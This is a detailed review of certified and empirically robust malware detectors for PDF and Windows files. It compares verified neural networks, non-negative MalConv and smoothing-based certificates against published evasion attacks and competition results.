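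They compared these "Robust" models, each named after the properties used in its training, with several others. "Retrained A+B" is a network trained on extra examples with subtrees added or removed, without any proof of robustness. "Ensemble A+B" examines versions of the document that each lack one subtree and flags the document if any version appears malicious. An attacker who inserts material into one subtree cannot affect the version that lacks that subtree. The monotonic model below is made of 100 small decision trees.

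| Model | False positive rate | A: delete in 1 | C: delete in 2 | B: insert in 1 | E: insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained A+B | 0.15% | 98.51% | 87.47% | 0% | 0% |
| Ensemble A+B | 0.26% | 97.22% | 7.43% | 99.97% | 0% |
| Monotonic | 1.78% | 7.67% | 0% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
| Robust B | 0.59% | 46.43% | 1.26% | 99.77% | 0% |
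| Robust A+B | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Robust A+B+E | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

The last four columns give verified robust accuracy on the malicious test files. Results for property D were almost the same as for E in every model shown. The best model's results were 99.68% for deletion in one subtree, 85.28% for deletion in two, and 91.86% for insertion. The paper's conclusion mislabels the first two figures as the results for insertion and deletion.

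The verified networks raised more false alarms than the ordinary one. Among the 2,698 harmless test files, the ordinary network wrongly flagged 2, Robust A+B flagged 15 and Robust A+B+E flagged 51. At those rates, an organisation that receives a million harmless PDFs would get about 700, 5,600 and 18,900 false alarms. These rates are still far lower than in some earlier work. When other researchers retrained a PDF detector on evasive malware without tightly limiting how the malware could be changed, its false positive rate reached 85%. Such malware can resemble harmless files so closely that a detector trained to flag it also flags ordinary documents.

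Protection against insertion weakened protection against deletion. Training for property B alone cut the verified figure for deletion in one subtree from 90.25% to 46.43%, and the monotonic model reached only 7.67%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between training goals. A likely mechanism is that malicious PDFs tend to lack things that ordinary documents contain, and an ordinary detector can treat their absence as suspicious. An attacker can remove that evidence by inserting the missing items, but not by deleting anything. A detector that must withstand insertions therefore has to rely on suspicious items that are present, which an attacker can delete. Training for both kinds of change at once, as in Robust A+B, restored most of the protection.

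The verified figures are lower bounds on robustness, and some are loose. For a model trained on property E alone, the verifier proved 99.21% of files safe against insertions anywhere but only 91.86% safe against insertions in one subtree. Inserting in one subtree is a special case of inserting anywhere, so the true figure for one subtree must be at least 99.21%. Attack results can overstate robustness. A gradient attack, which uses the network's parameters to choose changes, left 84.6% of files correctly classified by Retrained A+B when it could insert in one subtree, and 94.7% when it could insert anywhere. An attacker allowed to insert anywhere could have used the same changes as one limited to a single subtree, so the 94.7% reflects a poor search.

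### Evasions that existed only as feature lists

Chen and colleagues next ran an unrestricted gradient attack, which could flip any of the 3,514 features. It evaded the ordinary network on every file with at most 19 changes, and Robust A+B+E with at most 68. Robust A+B still classified 7.38% of files correctly after 200,000 iterations. However, that figure had stopped falling after 60, so a better search might have evaded the model on the remaining files too.

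Decision trees have no gradients, so Chen and colleagues attacked the monotonic models with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation method that looks for the smallest set of feature changes that flips the verdict. It succeeded on all 3,416 files with at most 15 changes each. Under the gradient attack, Robust A+B still classified 10.54% of files correctly at 15 changes, and they conclude that it is the more robust model. The comparison favours Robust A+B because only the mixed-integer program looks for the smallest successful change.

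Both attacks change a list of ones and zeros, and a changed list may not correspond to any working PDF. To find out how much this mattered, the team took 495 malicious files whose network activity they could observe in a sandbox (an isolated test computer). They rebuilt real PDFs from the evasive lists, ran the detectors on them and then checked which of the rebuilt files still behaved maliciously. These are the shares that the attacks failed to get past each detector:

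| Model | As feature lists | As rebuilt PDFs | As rebuilt PDFs that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 28.48% | 98.78% |
| Robust A+B+E | 0% | 40.61% | 87.88% |
| Robust A+B | 7.38% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Average of all neural networks | 0.62% | 35.23% | 94.25% |
| Monotonic | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the apparent evasions disappeared once the files were rebuilt. Paths in a real document depend on one another, so adding one object can bring in others and give the rebuilt file different features from those the attack chose. Other rebuilt files evaded the detector but were no longer malware. This was true of every evasion of the monotonic models, because the mixed-integer program had deleted the malicious code. An attacker can evade a monotonic detector only by deleting features, and the most useful ones to delete tend to be those that make the file dangerous.

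Attacks on feature lists therefore make a detector look weaker than it is against real files. The last column makes a detector look stronger than it is, because neither attack was designed to keep the malware working. The ordinary network did better than Robust A+B+E by that measure, but an attack on real files soon got every file past the ordinary network.

### Attacks that produced working malware

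The evolutionary attack, which builds on a method that Xu, Qi and Evans published in 2016, works on real files throughout. It makes random changes to a malicious PDF, discards versions that stop behaving maliciously in the sandbox, and continues from those with promising suspicion scores. The attacker needs to see the detector's scores but not its parameters. Chen and colleagues improved the search and ran it on the same 495 files. It evaded four of the detectors on every file:

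| Model | Fewest feature changes for any file | Feature changes needed to evade on all files | Mutations needed to evade on all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 49 | 133 | 2 |
| Retrained A+B | 39 | 252 | 6 |
| Ensemble A+B | 134 | 300 | 7 |
| Robust A+B | 159 | 475 | 43 |

A mutation inserts, deletes or replaces one object, and can change many features at once. The attack needed up to 2 mutations to get files past the ordinary network, and one was enough for more than 99% of them. Against Robust A+B, it needed up to 43 mutations, about 21 times as many, and up to 475 feature changes, 3.6 times as many as against the ordinary network.

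The comparison gives some evidence that the properties themselves, and not just training on harder examples, made the detector harder to evade. Retrained A+B withstood deletions almost as well as Robust A+B but had no verified protection against insertion, and it was evaded within 6 mutations. Ensemble A+B had strong guarantees for a single insertion or deletion but almost none for deletions in two subtrees, and it was evaded within 7. Only Robust A+B had high verified accuracy on all three properties. The comparison includes only one model of each kind, so it is suggestive at most, but it supports the reasoning of Chen and colleagues that an attack is a sequence of simple steps, and that a detector that withstands each step alone forces the attacker to find longer sequences.

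The extra effort was mostly computer time. Evading each of the four detectors took between three days and two weeks on one desktop running 32 virtual machines. That could deter someone who sends malware in bulk and has to evade several detectors, but probably not someone preparing a single targeted attack. The attack depends on seeing the detector's scores, so revealing only verdicts would make it harder.

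The evolutionary attack made little progress against the monotonic model and Robust A+B+E, partly because it sometimes deleted the malicious code. Chen and colleagues therefore designed adaptive versions tailored to each detector's guarantee. Against the monotonic model, the attack moved the malicious code within the document instead of deleting it. One move was enough to evade detection for about 70% of the files, and the model's accuracy fell to zero at 10 feature changes. The monotonic guarantee still held, because it covers only additions and moving code also removes it from its old position.

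Relocation did not work against Robust A+B in experiments. Strictly, the proof does not cover relocation, although Chen and colleagues explain the result by saying that properties A and B do. Relocation combines a deletion with an insertion, while each property covers only one of the two, starting from the original file.

The adaptive attack on Robust A+B spread its changes over many subtrees because the guarantees apply to one subtree at a time. This lowered the median number of mutations from 11 to 8 but raised the median number of feature changes from 228 to 289. The attack on Robust A+B+E combined spreading with relocation. After three weeks, the detector still caught 44% of the files. The search had stalled by then, and Chen and colleagues say it would need improvement to evade the model completely, so a better attack could lower the 44%.

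### Starting from a harmless file

All five properties concern changes to a malicious file, whereas a reverse mimicry attack starts from a harmless document and puts malicious code into it. Chen and colleagues produced 250 such files that behaved maliciously. Robust A+B, the ordinary network, Retrained A+B and Ensemble A+B detected none of them. The monotonic model detected 122 (48.8%) and Robust A+B+E detected 127 (50.8%). A difference of five files is too small to establish an advantage for Robust A+B+E, although the paper presents it as one.

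Property E does not fully cover this attack, even though putting malicious code inside a harmless document looks the same as adding harmless material around the code. The attack transfers only the parts that a scanning tool identifies as suspicious, so the new file lacks the rest of the original malware. Property E does not allow for such losses, and the proof does not apply if the detector relied on anything that was left out.

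The same reasoning explains the monotonic model's partial success. The model guarantees that the harmless document cannot hide the transferred code if that code's features would trigger an alarm on their own. For about half the files, the features evidently would not trigger one. A guarantee against unlimited additions is useful only if the detector recognises the smallest piece of malware that still works, and the proof does not ensure that it will.

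### Tests on newer documents

The Contagio files date from 2013 or earlier, and the sandbox ran an old version of Adobe's reader on Windows XP. A group led from Wuhan University has since tested one of the models on a newer and wider collection of files, in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The model is identifiable as Robust A+B+E from its accuracy and false positive rate on the original data. It still caught 97.04% of the malicious files but flagged about 25% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.89% on the Contagio test set. The group argues that training for robustness had emphasised evasive malware at the expense of ordinary documents.

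A second set of tests suggests that the age of the training data also contributed. In *VAPD*, Liu, Ming and colleagues trained several detectors on Contagio and ran them on about 32,000 other files, many of them recent. Their reported precision and recall imply that Robust A+B+E flagged about 15% of the harmless documents, compared with about 13% for PDFrate, which has no robustness training, and about 7% for Hidost. The five properties concern only malicious files and don't limit false alarms, so a detector that flagged every PDF would satisfy all five.

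Liu and colleagues collected 138 PDFs that organised hacking groups had used in real attacks. The verified model, Robust A+B+E, detected 124 of them, while PDFrate detected 89 and Hidost 90. These PDFs were not variations on the test files, so the proofs do not explain the result. Training against insertions and deletions may have led the network to rely on more stable signs of malware, although some of the advantage could come from its flagging more documents in general.

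In the VAPD tests, Robust A+B+E again caught 44% of files under the adaptive evolutionary attack, and it caught 53% under reverse mimicry. VAPD, the team's own uncertified detector, learns to reconstruct the features of harmless PDFs and flags documents that it reconstructs badly. Its false positive rate was 0.85% on the Contagio test set. It caught 94% and 89% of files under the same two attacks, so it did better than the verified detector against attacks outside the verified properties. But Chen and colleagues designed the adaptive attack against their own models, not VAPD's reconstruction method, so VAPD may be weaker than these figures suggest.

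### The parser and a later certificate

Every proof in the PDF study starts from the list of ones and zeros, so it depends on the parser that produces the list. A parser can mishandle a damaged or deliberately malformed PDF that still runs its malicious code in a PDF reader. Chen and colleagues used a parser adapted to such files, which processed 3,416 of the 3,448 malicious test files. The verified accuracy figures leave out the other 32. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu and colleagues cite tests in which every parser examined failed on hundreds of malicious samples, and they criticise detectors based on Hidost's features for this dependence. If the parser and the PDF reader interpret a file differently, the certificate covers only the parser's interpretation.

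*CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024), a later PDF detector, uses randomized smoothing instead of interval analysis. It aims to certify robustness to changes in both the feature list and the file itself. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes CertRob's method as smoothing under constraints on the features, with priorities based on Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a verdict. Unlike the interval method, smoothing doesn't require a network small enough to analyse. But a smoothing certificate that counted changed features would need a very large radius to match property B, because inserting pages from one ordinary document can flip hundreds of features, and the proof for property B allows for all 1,195.

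## Windows malware detectors built so that added content cannot help

A Windows program usually still runs after someone adds data that it never uses, so an attacker can pad malware with large amounts of harmless data. In 2018, researchers proposed detectors in which such padding could never lower the suspicion score. The guarantee holds for simple detectors that check a list of features, but it failed for the best-known example, a neural network called non-negative MalConv. Other researchers later got 96% of their malware samples past a version of it by appending pieces of ordinary programs.

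### Counting only evidence of malice

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, start from a linear detector, which flags a file if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b ≥ 0.

Each feature x is 1 if the file contains a particular item and 0 if it does not. An ordinary detector gives negative weights to items typical of harmless programs, so an attacker can add those items until the sum drops below zero. Fleshman and colleagues reset a weight to zero whenever training pushes it below zero, so adding an item cannot lower the sum. The constant b must be negative, or the detector would flag everything, so a file with no suspicious items passes.

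This design suits malware detection because attackers want malicious files to look harmless, and nobody wants their own harmless program to look malicious. The detector can therefore ignore signs of harmlessness without giving attackers a new way to exploit it.

Fleshman and colleagues extended the argument to neural networks with a single output. They stated that the method works as long as the final layer's weights, and the values entering that layer, are non-negative. Their main test case was MalConv, which reads a file's raw bytes in four steps:

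1. A lookup table, called an embedding layer, turns each byte into eight numbers.
2. Filters scan the file in blocks of 500 bytes and give each block a value.
3. For each filter, the network keeps only the largest value found anywhere in the file.
4. The last layers combine these maxima into a score.

The network fills the space after a short file with a special padding value, up to a length of about 2.1 million bytes.

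### Tests on malware, spam and images

Fleshman and colleagues attacked both versions of MalConv by appending an unused section to each of 1,000 malicious files, using the network's parameters to choose the contents. They also attacked linear detectors that look for short byte sequences in programs or for words in emails.

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Evasion rate, ordinary | Evasion rate, non-negative |
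|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 emails | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 emails | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

For the linear detectors, the zeros follow directly from the formula. With the ordinary versions, adding seven words was enough for every spam message in the 2006 collection to evade detection, and four words were enough in the 2007 collection. But even without an attack, the protection reduced the share of spam caught in the 2006 collection from 99.3% to 82.0%.

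In theory, non-negative MalConv should have had no evasions either. Fleshman and colleagues traced the 0.6% to the padding value. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average than harmless ones, so both versions of the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Appended content replaces padding, and in a few small files this was enough to change the verdict, whether the added bytes were random or chosen. Fleshman and colleagues suggested fixing the padding's entries in the lookup table at zero.

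Fleshman and colleagues also tried the idea on images, where it helped much less. Image classifiers usually end in a softmax, which converts the class scores into shares that add up to one. An attacker can therefore lower the share for "cat" by adding evidence for "potato", without removing any of the cat. Earlier work had also proved that a non-negative network with a softmax can be rewritten as an equivalent unconstrained one. To avoid these problems, they gave each class its own yes-or-no output. This lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it gave no protection when the attacker would accept any wrong label, and stronger attacks defeated it even when the attacker needed a particular label.

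### Where the guarantee failed

Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, tested appending on more than 6,000 malicious files, all of which both networks had originally detected. They limited the added material to 40% of the original file's size. These are the shares of files that evaded each network:

| Appended material | MalConv | Non-negative MalConv |
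|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 12.29% | 0.67% |
| Sections of harmless programs | 39.43% | 96.04% |
| Harmless bytes chosen with the detector's scores | 69.54% | 95.45% |
| Bytes generated by a model trained on harmless programs | 73.24% | 99.97% |

The constrained network resisted random bytes, but it was easier to evade than the ordinary network when the added content resembled a harmless program. The guarantee was meant to cover these attacks, because they only added content.

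Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) argue in *MAL2GCN*, which first appeared in 2021, that the embedding layer prevents MalConv as a whole from being monotonic, even if every number in the lookup table is non-negative.

A detector with two features shows how an unconstrained early layer can undo a non-negative final one. Let m be 1 if a file contains a certain malicious item, and h be 1 if it contains a certain harmless item. The first layer computes

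u = max(0, 3m − 2h).

The final layer multiplies u by 1, and the detector flags any score of 2 or more. A file with only the malicious item scores 3, so the detector flags it. Adding the harmless item lowers the score to 1, so the file passes. This detector meets the condition that Fleshman and colleagues stated, because the final weight and the value entering the final layer are both non-negative, but it is not monotonic. If the first layer's weights also had to be non-negative, the −2 would become 0 and the score would stay at 3.

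A lookup table causes a similar problem even without negative numbers, because its inputs are labels rather than quantities. Suppose the table's entry for padding is 0.3 and its entry for some harmless byte is 0.1. Appending that byte replaces 0.3 with 0.1, so adding to the file lowers a number inside the network. Yes-or-no features avoid this, since adding an item always changes a 0 to a 1. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) uses such features from 129,013 Android apps and reports that non-negative weights could make networks fully resistant to an attack that adds features.

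Kargarnovin and colleagues measured the effect of constraining only some layers of their detector, Mal2GCN. Mal2GCN represents a program as a graph of functions that call one another, and describes each function by the Windows functions and text strings it uses. They made 2,000 variants of one malicious program by injecting harmless-looking code into its source code. The detector caught 40.05% of the variants with no constraints, 8.55% with only the final classifier constrained, 98.85% with only the earlier graph layers constrained, and 100% with both constrained. Because all the variants came from one program, these figures are better evidence about the constraints than about how well Mal2GCN would detect other malware.

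The embedding layer probably doesn't fully explain why appended bytes can evade MalConv. The Android detector of Herzog and colleagues, which takes maxima before its monotonic final stage, also has an unconstrained first stage, yet additions cannot lower its score. MalConv takes maxima too. Appended bytes change only the existing block where old and new material meet, so the old maxima should survive unless they came from padding. Lost padding is probably not the main cause, because random bytes would then work about as well as pieces of harmless programs. Ebrahimi and colleagues found evasion rates of 0.67% for random bytes and 96.04% for harmless pieces.

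A more likely cause is the softmax. *Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019) describes a public version of non-negative MalConv, used in a 2019 competition, as having a softmax with one output for each class. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that their target was featured in the same competition. With two outputs, the verdict depends on which is larger. If the malicious output is 3 and the harmless output is 1, appended material can raise the harmless output to 4 and flip the verdict without lowering either output. Fleshman and colleagues used a single output, which could explain why they measured 0.6% and Ebrahimi and colleagues measured 96%. Fleshman and colleagues also used a simple one-step attack, and a stronger one might have succeeded more often. An experiment that changed only the output layer would show how much each factor matters.

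### Changes the guarantee never covered

Fleshman and colleagues limited their claim to added content and excluded packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and so hides its original bytes. They aimed to force attackers into this more difficult kind of change. The monotonic tree models for PDF files had the same limit, since attackers could evade them by moving malicious code.

How hard such changes are to make depends on the attacker. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out that people who buy malware as a service may not have its source code, which they would need to remove some features. The malware's author has the source code. When Kargarnovin and colleagues tested their 2,000 variants on non-negative MalConv, 99.92% evaded it, compared with 92.85% for ordinary MalConv. The attack added code to the source, but compiling the altered source produced a very different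 file. They suggest that many of the byte sequences that had counted as malicious were no longer there. If so, the attack also removed evidence, and the result would not contradict even a valid proof about appending. Certificates that count changed bytes cover replacements, but only up to a fixed number of bytes.

Mal2GCN's guarantee has a similar limit. The proof covers harmless calls and strings added inside the malware's existing functions. It does not extend to changes in the number of functions, because it treats the call graph as fixed and the detector averages over all functions. Kargarnovin and colleagues also list packing and encrypted strings among the ways to evade any detector that does not run the program.

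### The competitions of 2019 and 2020

In August 2019, the security company Endgame, now part of Elastic, and two partners invited the public to evade three malware detectors: MalConv, non-negative MalConv and EMBER. EMBER is a set of decision trees that uses features such as a file's headers and imports. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received the code and parameters of all three models and fifty malicious files. Each modified file had to behave as the original did. Contestants earned one point for each model that a file evaded, for a maximum of 150.

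MRG Effitas, one of the contest's partners, reports in *Machine learning evasion contest* that about 70 people registered and 11 evaded at least one model. William Fleshman, who has the same name as the lead author of the 2018 paper, was the first to reach 150 points, and another contestant did so a few hours later. Ceschin and colleagues also report evading all three models with every file. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* gives a provisional score of 133 for the company's own entrant. The entrants appended data, added sections taken from harmless programs, or packed the files.

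Some of these changes fell outside the non-negative guarantee, but others should have been covered. Ceschin and colleagues found that appending text strings from harmless programs got many files past all three models, including the non-negative one. Their final method placed the malware inside a new program and added material from Windows system files. In one example, the non-negative network classified the original file as malicious with 75% confidence and the altered version as harmless with 99% confidence. It had classified the system file that supplied the added material as harmless with only 73% confidence. If a detector counts only evidence of malice, adding malware to a file should not increase its confidence that the file is harmless. The example therefore fits the softmax explanation, although moving the malware also changed how its bytes fell into blocks.

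The organisers had lowered the detection thresholds until each model caught all fifty original files. As a result, both neural networks flagged more than half of harmless files, while EMBER flagged fewer than 5 in 1,000. Ceschin and colleagues measured false positive rates of 71.21% for MalConv, 87.72% for non-negative MalConv and 0% for EMBER on the 448 executable programs in a fresh Windows installation. The low thresholds made evasion harder, because an altered file could get past either neural network only if it scored as more harmless than most of those programs. But networks this inaccurate are a poor guide to how a well-trained non-negative detector would perform. Elastic warned that none of the three models was ready for production.

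MRG Effitas concluded that defenders should combine machine learning with signatures and behavioural analysis, though this would probably cause more false alarms. Traditional signatures still caught most files with appended data. ESET also advised against relying on machine learning alone and recommended unpacking files before classifying them. Ceschin and colleagues recommended models that respond to the presence of malicious features instead of their frequency, so that harmless material cannot dilute those features.

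For the next edition, the organisers hid two of the three models from the attackers. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that about 60 people registered and five evaded at least one model. Ceschin and Botacin won by evading all three with every file. They re-encoded the malicious content, which an additions-only guarantee would not cover, and added unused imports. One of the hidden models was their own entry in a new contest for defenders. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the detector that won that contest. The detector combined several kinds of classifier with a defence that tracks earlier submissions.

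### Appending attacks in 2025 and 2026

Unconstrained detectors are vulnerable to additions. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) attacked a Windows detector that examines which system functions a program imports. Adding 20 imports typical of a chosen category of harmless software cut the share of malware detected from 87.5% to 30%. A monotonic classifier using the same list of imports would rule out this attack on any file it had flagged, but it could not treat ordinary imports as a sign that a program is harmless.

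Raw-byte networks can resist padding much better than the 2018 results suggest. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained an ordinary MalConv on 184,103 Windows files. At most 1% of files evaded it when random or harmless bytes were appended. When the attacker chose the padding with full knowledge of the network, 2.6% of files evaded it with 1 kilobyte added and 16.8% with 10 kilobytes. These figures cover only the attacks tried, and the rise between the two sizes suggests that larger additions would succeed more often. The network also flagged 29.9% of harmless files built with a set of programming tools missing from its training data. It had apparently learned to recognise how familiar harmless programs were built, which may partly explain why a little harmless padding rarely changed its verdict.

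*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that any detector robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic detector on suitably transformed features. This result is of limited use because the transformed feature can be the detector's own score. The paper's practical method learns a transformation from examples of attacks, and the paper claims only empirical robustness for it.

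Herzog and colleagues address two weaknesses of earlier monotonic detectors. Those models lost accuracy (one team reported a drop of about 13% in the detection rate), and they could not use features missing from their original list. In Herzog and colleagues' Android data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Their detector, MalSets, converts the text of any feature into numbers, so it can use new ones. They report accuracy on unaltered apps in line with the best existing detectors. They also tried five families of attack, including attacks with full knowledge of the model, and none evaded it. All of these attacks were limited to additions, the only changes the proof covers.

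## Malware detectors certified for a limited number of changed bytes

A monotonic detector can withstand unlimited additions, but its guarantee ends once an attacker removes or rewrites something. Since 2023, researchers have built Windows malware detectors with a different kind of certificate, which covers any change to a limited number of bytes. One detector's certificates cover changes of up to 128 bytes for most of its test files. Other detectors' certificates can cover tens of thousands of bytes if the changes lie in one stretch of the file. Many published attacks change more bytes than these certificates cover or alter many places at once. The detectors have stopped some attacks that fall outside their certificates and missed others.

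### Measuring the distance between programs

The distances used for images compare two inputs position by position, which does not suit programs. Byte values work as labels, and changing one by 0.09 gives a value that no file can contain. Programs also vary in length. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one place, so the old and new versions can differ at almost every position.

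*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one byte sequence into another. Inserting one byte then changes the file by a distance of 1. As with the PDF certificates, the certified set includes many files that would not run.

### Voting on what random deletion leaves behind

RS-Del is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes bytes instead of adding noise. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte in each copy with a fixed probability p, and classifies what remains with a MalConv network trained on files with bytes deleted in the same way. The file gets the label that the network assigns to the majority of the copies.

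Deletion alone is enough to protect against all three kinds of edit. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all of them, and the remainder could equally have come from the original file. Only the other copies can produce a different vote, so the attacker can reduce the winning share of the vote, μ, by at most 1 − p^r. Insertions and deletions can do no more damage than this. The verdict holds while the share stays at or above one half, which gives a radius of

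r = log(3/2 − μ) / log p, rounded down.

If p is 99.5% and the vote is unanimous, the radius is 138 bytes. If 90% of the copies agree, it is 101 bytes.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on about 13,900 files from a collection called Sleipnir2:

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
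| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

With 99.5% of bytes deleted, the detector was correct and certified at a radius of 128 bytes for 91% of files. Each certificate used 4,000 copies and holds with 95% probability, lower than the 99.9% Cohen and colleagues used for images. The median radius is almost the maximum of 138 bytes, so more agreement among the copies would barely increase it. A larger radius requires deleting more bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the detector can work with so little of each file because some clues, such as file size and byte frequencies, survive deletion. They add that these collections may be easy to classify. On a second collection, VTFeed, deleting 99% of bytes cut accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

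A defender can increase protection for malicious files by reducing it for harmless ones. When the system flagged any file with at least 5% of its copies classified as malicious, the median certified radius rose to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 bytes for harmless ones. Huang and colleagues made the underlying network stricter to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the share of missed malware stayed at about 7%.

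### Attacks from 17 bytes to 2 megabytes

Huang and colleagues ran published attacks against ordinary MalConv and RS-Del, using 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. The table gives the share of detected files that evaded each detector, with Sleipnir2 first and VTFeed second. The sizes in the table are median edit distances on Sleipnir2.

| Type of attack | Attacker's access | Size | Ordinary MalConv | RS-Del |
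|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing header fields | Scores | 17 bytes | 0.6% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Editing an obsolete header | Scores | 58 bytes | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Moving code | Scores | 17.2 KB | 0.8% / 10.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Moving code | Full | 17.2 KB | 73.8% / 94.1% | 56.7% / 74.5% |
| Filling unused space | Full | 34.7 KB | 57.9% / 96.0% | 85.3% / 43.9% |
| Adding sections of harmless programs | Scores | 2.1 MB | 99.2% / 76.2% | 54.1% / 100% |

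The version of RS-Del in these tests deleted 97% of bytes, which limits its certified radius to 22 bytes. Only the first attack typically changed that few bytes. Huang and colleagues remark that both header attacks tend to fall within their certificates, but the 58-byte attack does so only for versions that delete more bytes. The header attacks also barely worked on the ordinary network, so they are a weak test of the defence.

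Attacks that exceeded the certified limit sometimes failed. The attack that moves code changed several hundred times as many bytes as the certificate allowed, but it failed on 43% of the Sleipnir2 files even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. No proof guarantees this resistance, and it varied with the data. The attack that fills unused space worked better against RS-Del than against the ordinary network on one collection and worse on the other.

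The 54.1% for added sections probably makes RS-Del look stronger than it is. When Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on files they had optimised against ordinary MalConv, 99.6% evaded it. An attack aimed directly at RS-Del should do at least as well, so the direct search must have been poor. The other large attacks transferred badly, with evasion rates below 3%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the largest additions swamp the malicious content. They call certification against changes of thousands or millions of bytes an open problem.

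### Voting on chunks

Another approach gives up protection against scattered edits to cover much larger changes in one place. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DRSM*, divide a 2-megabyte input into 4 to 24 equal windows, run MalConv on each window separately and take the majority verdict. If each window has w bytes, an attacker who alters one continuous stretch of p bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1

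windows, where the brackets mean rounding up and the extra window allows for a stretch that straddles a boundary. Each touched window can switch from "malicious" to "harmless", which narrows the lead by two votes. A malicious verdict is therefore certain to stand if "malicious" leads by at least 2Δ. The proof involves no random sampling, so it has no chance error.

With 24 windows of roughly 85,000 bytes each, an altered stretch no longer than one window can overlap two windows. A vote of 15 to 9 keeps its majority even if both windows switch sides, but a vote of 13 to 11 may not. DRSM was correct and certified against such changes for 54% of test files. Its accuracy on unaltered files was 90.2%, compared with 98.6% for ordinary MalConv. With only four windows, accuracy rose to 98.2%, but the certified share fell to 12.2%, because a malicious file then needs all four votes to be certified.

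Saha and colleagues include inserted bytes in their threat model, but their count of touched windows is correct only if the rest of the file stays in place. Inserting bytes in the middle shifts everything after them across the window boundaries. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) solves this by first padding the headers and each section of the program to a whole number of chunks, so that added material can't misalign the other sections.

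Their chunks are much smaller, from 512 to 4,096 bytes. They require a lead of 2Δ against overwriting but only Δ against additions, because added chunks bring new "harmless" votes without removing "malicious" ones. (This condition appears to be one vote too lenient when added bytes share a chunk with existing content, since that chunk's vote can switch. The slip matters only for files at the very edge of certification.)

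Take a file of 200 chunks of 512 bytes, about 100 kilobytes in all, with 170 votes for "malicious" and 30 for "harmless". The lead of 140 protects it if an attacker overwrites a stretch of about 35,000 bytes or adds about 70,000. Gibert and colleagues measured the share of test files that their MalConv version classified correctly with a certificate:

| Size of change, as a share of the file | Overwritten | Added |
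|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros result from majority voting, because an attacker who controls half the chunks, or adds as many chunks as the file already has, can outvote the rest.

These certificates cover far more changed bytes than RS-Del's, but they don't cover every set of changes that RS-Del's does. Each edit may touch two chunks, so 35 tiny edits spread through the example file could reach the limit of its certificate against overwriting. RS-Del with 99.5% deletion can cover more than a hundred single-byte edits anywhere in the file.

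### The two methods under the same attacks

Gibert and colleagues compared the methods on 500 malicious files, using attacks that adjusted the added content based on each detector's scores. These are the detection rates for the MalConv versions. The last column gives the share of files that the chunk-based detector was certified to detect no matter what content the attacker chose.

| Type of attack | Ordinary MalConv | RS-Del | Chunk-based | Certified |
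|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% | – |
| 10,000 bytes at the end and in unused space | 85.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Ten sections from harmless programs | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Several of these combined | 33.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

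The chunk-based results are strong because the figures in the certified column don't depend on how well the attack searched. RS-Del again detected many files after thousands of bytes were changed, though it did worse than the ordinary network against the first attack.

However, the comparison may be unfair to RS-Del. Gibert and colleagues say they removed bytes with a probability of 3%, "as in" the original work, but Huang and colleagues deleted 97% of bytes in their attack tests. If Gibert and colleagues did use 3%, their detector kept nearly the whole file, and by the formula above its certificate would not cover even one changed byte.

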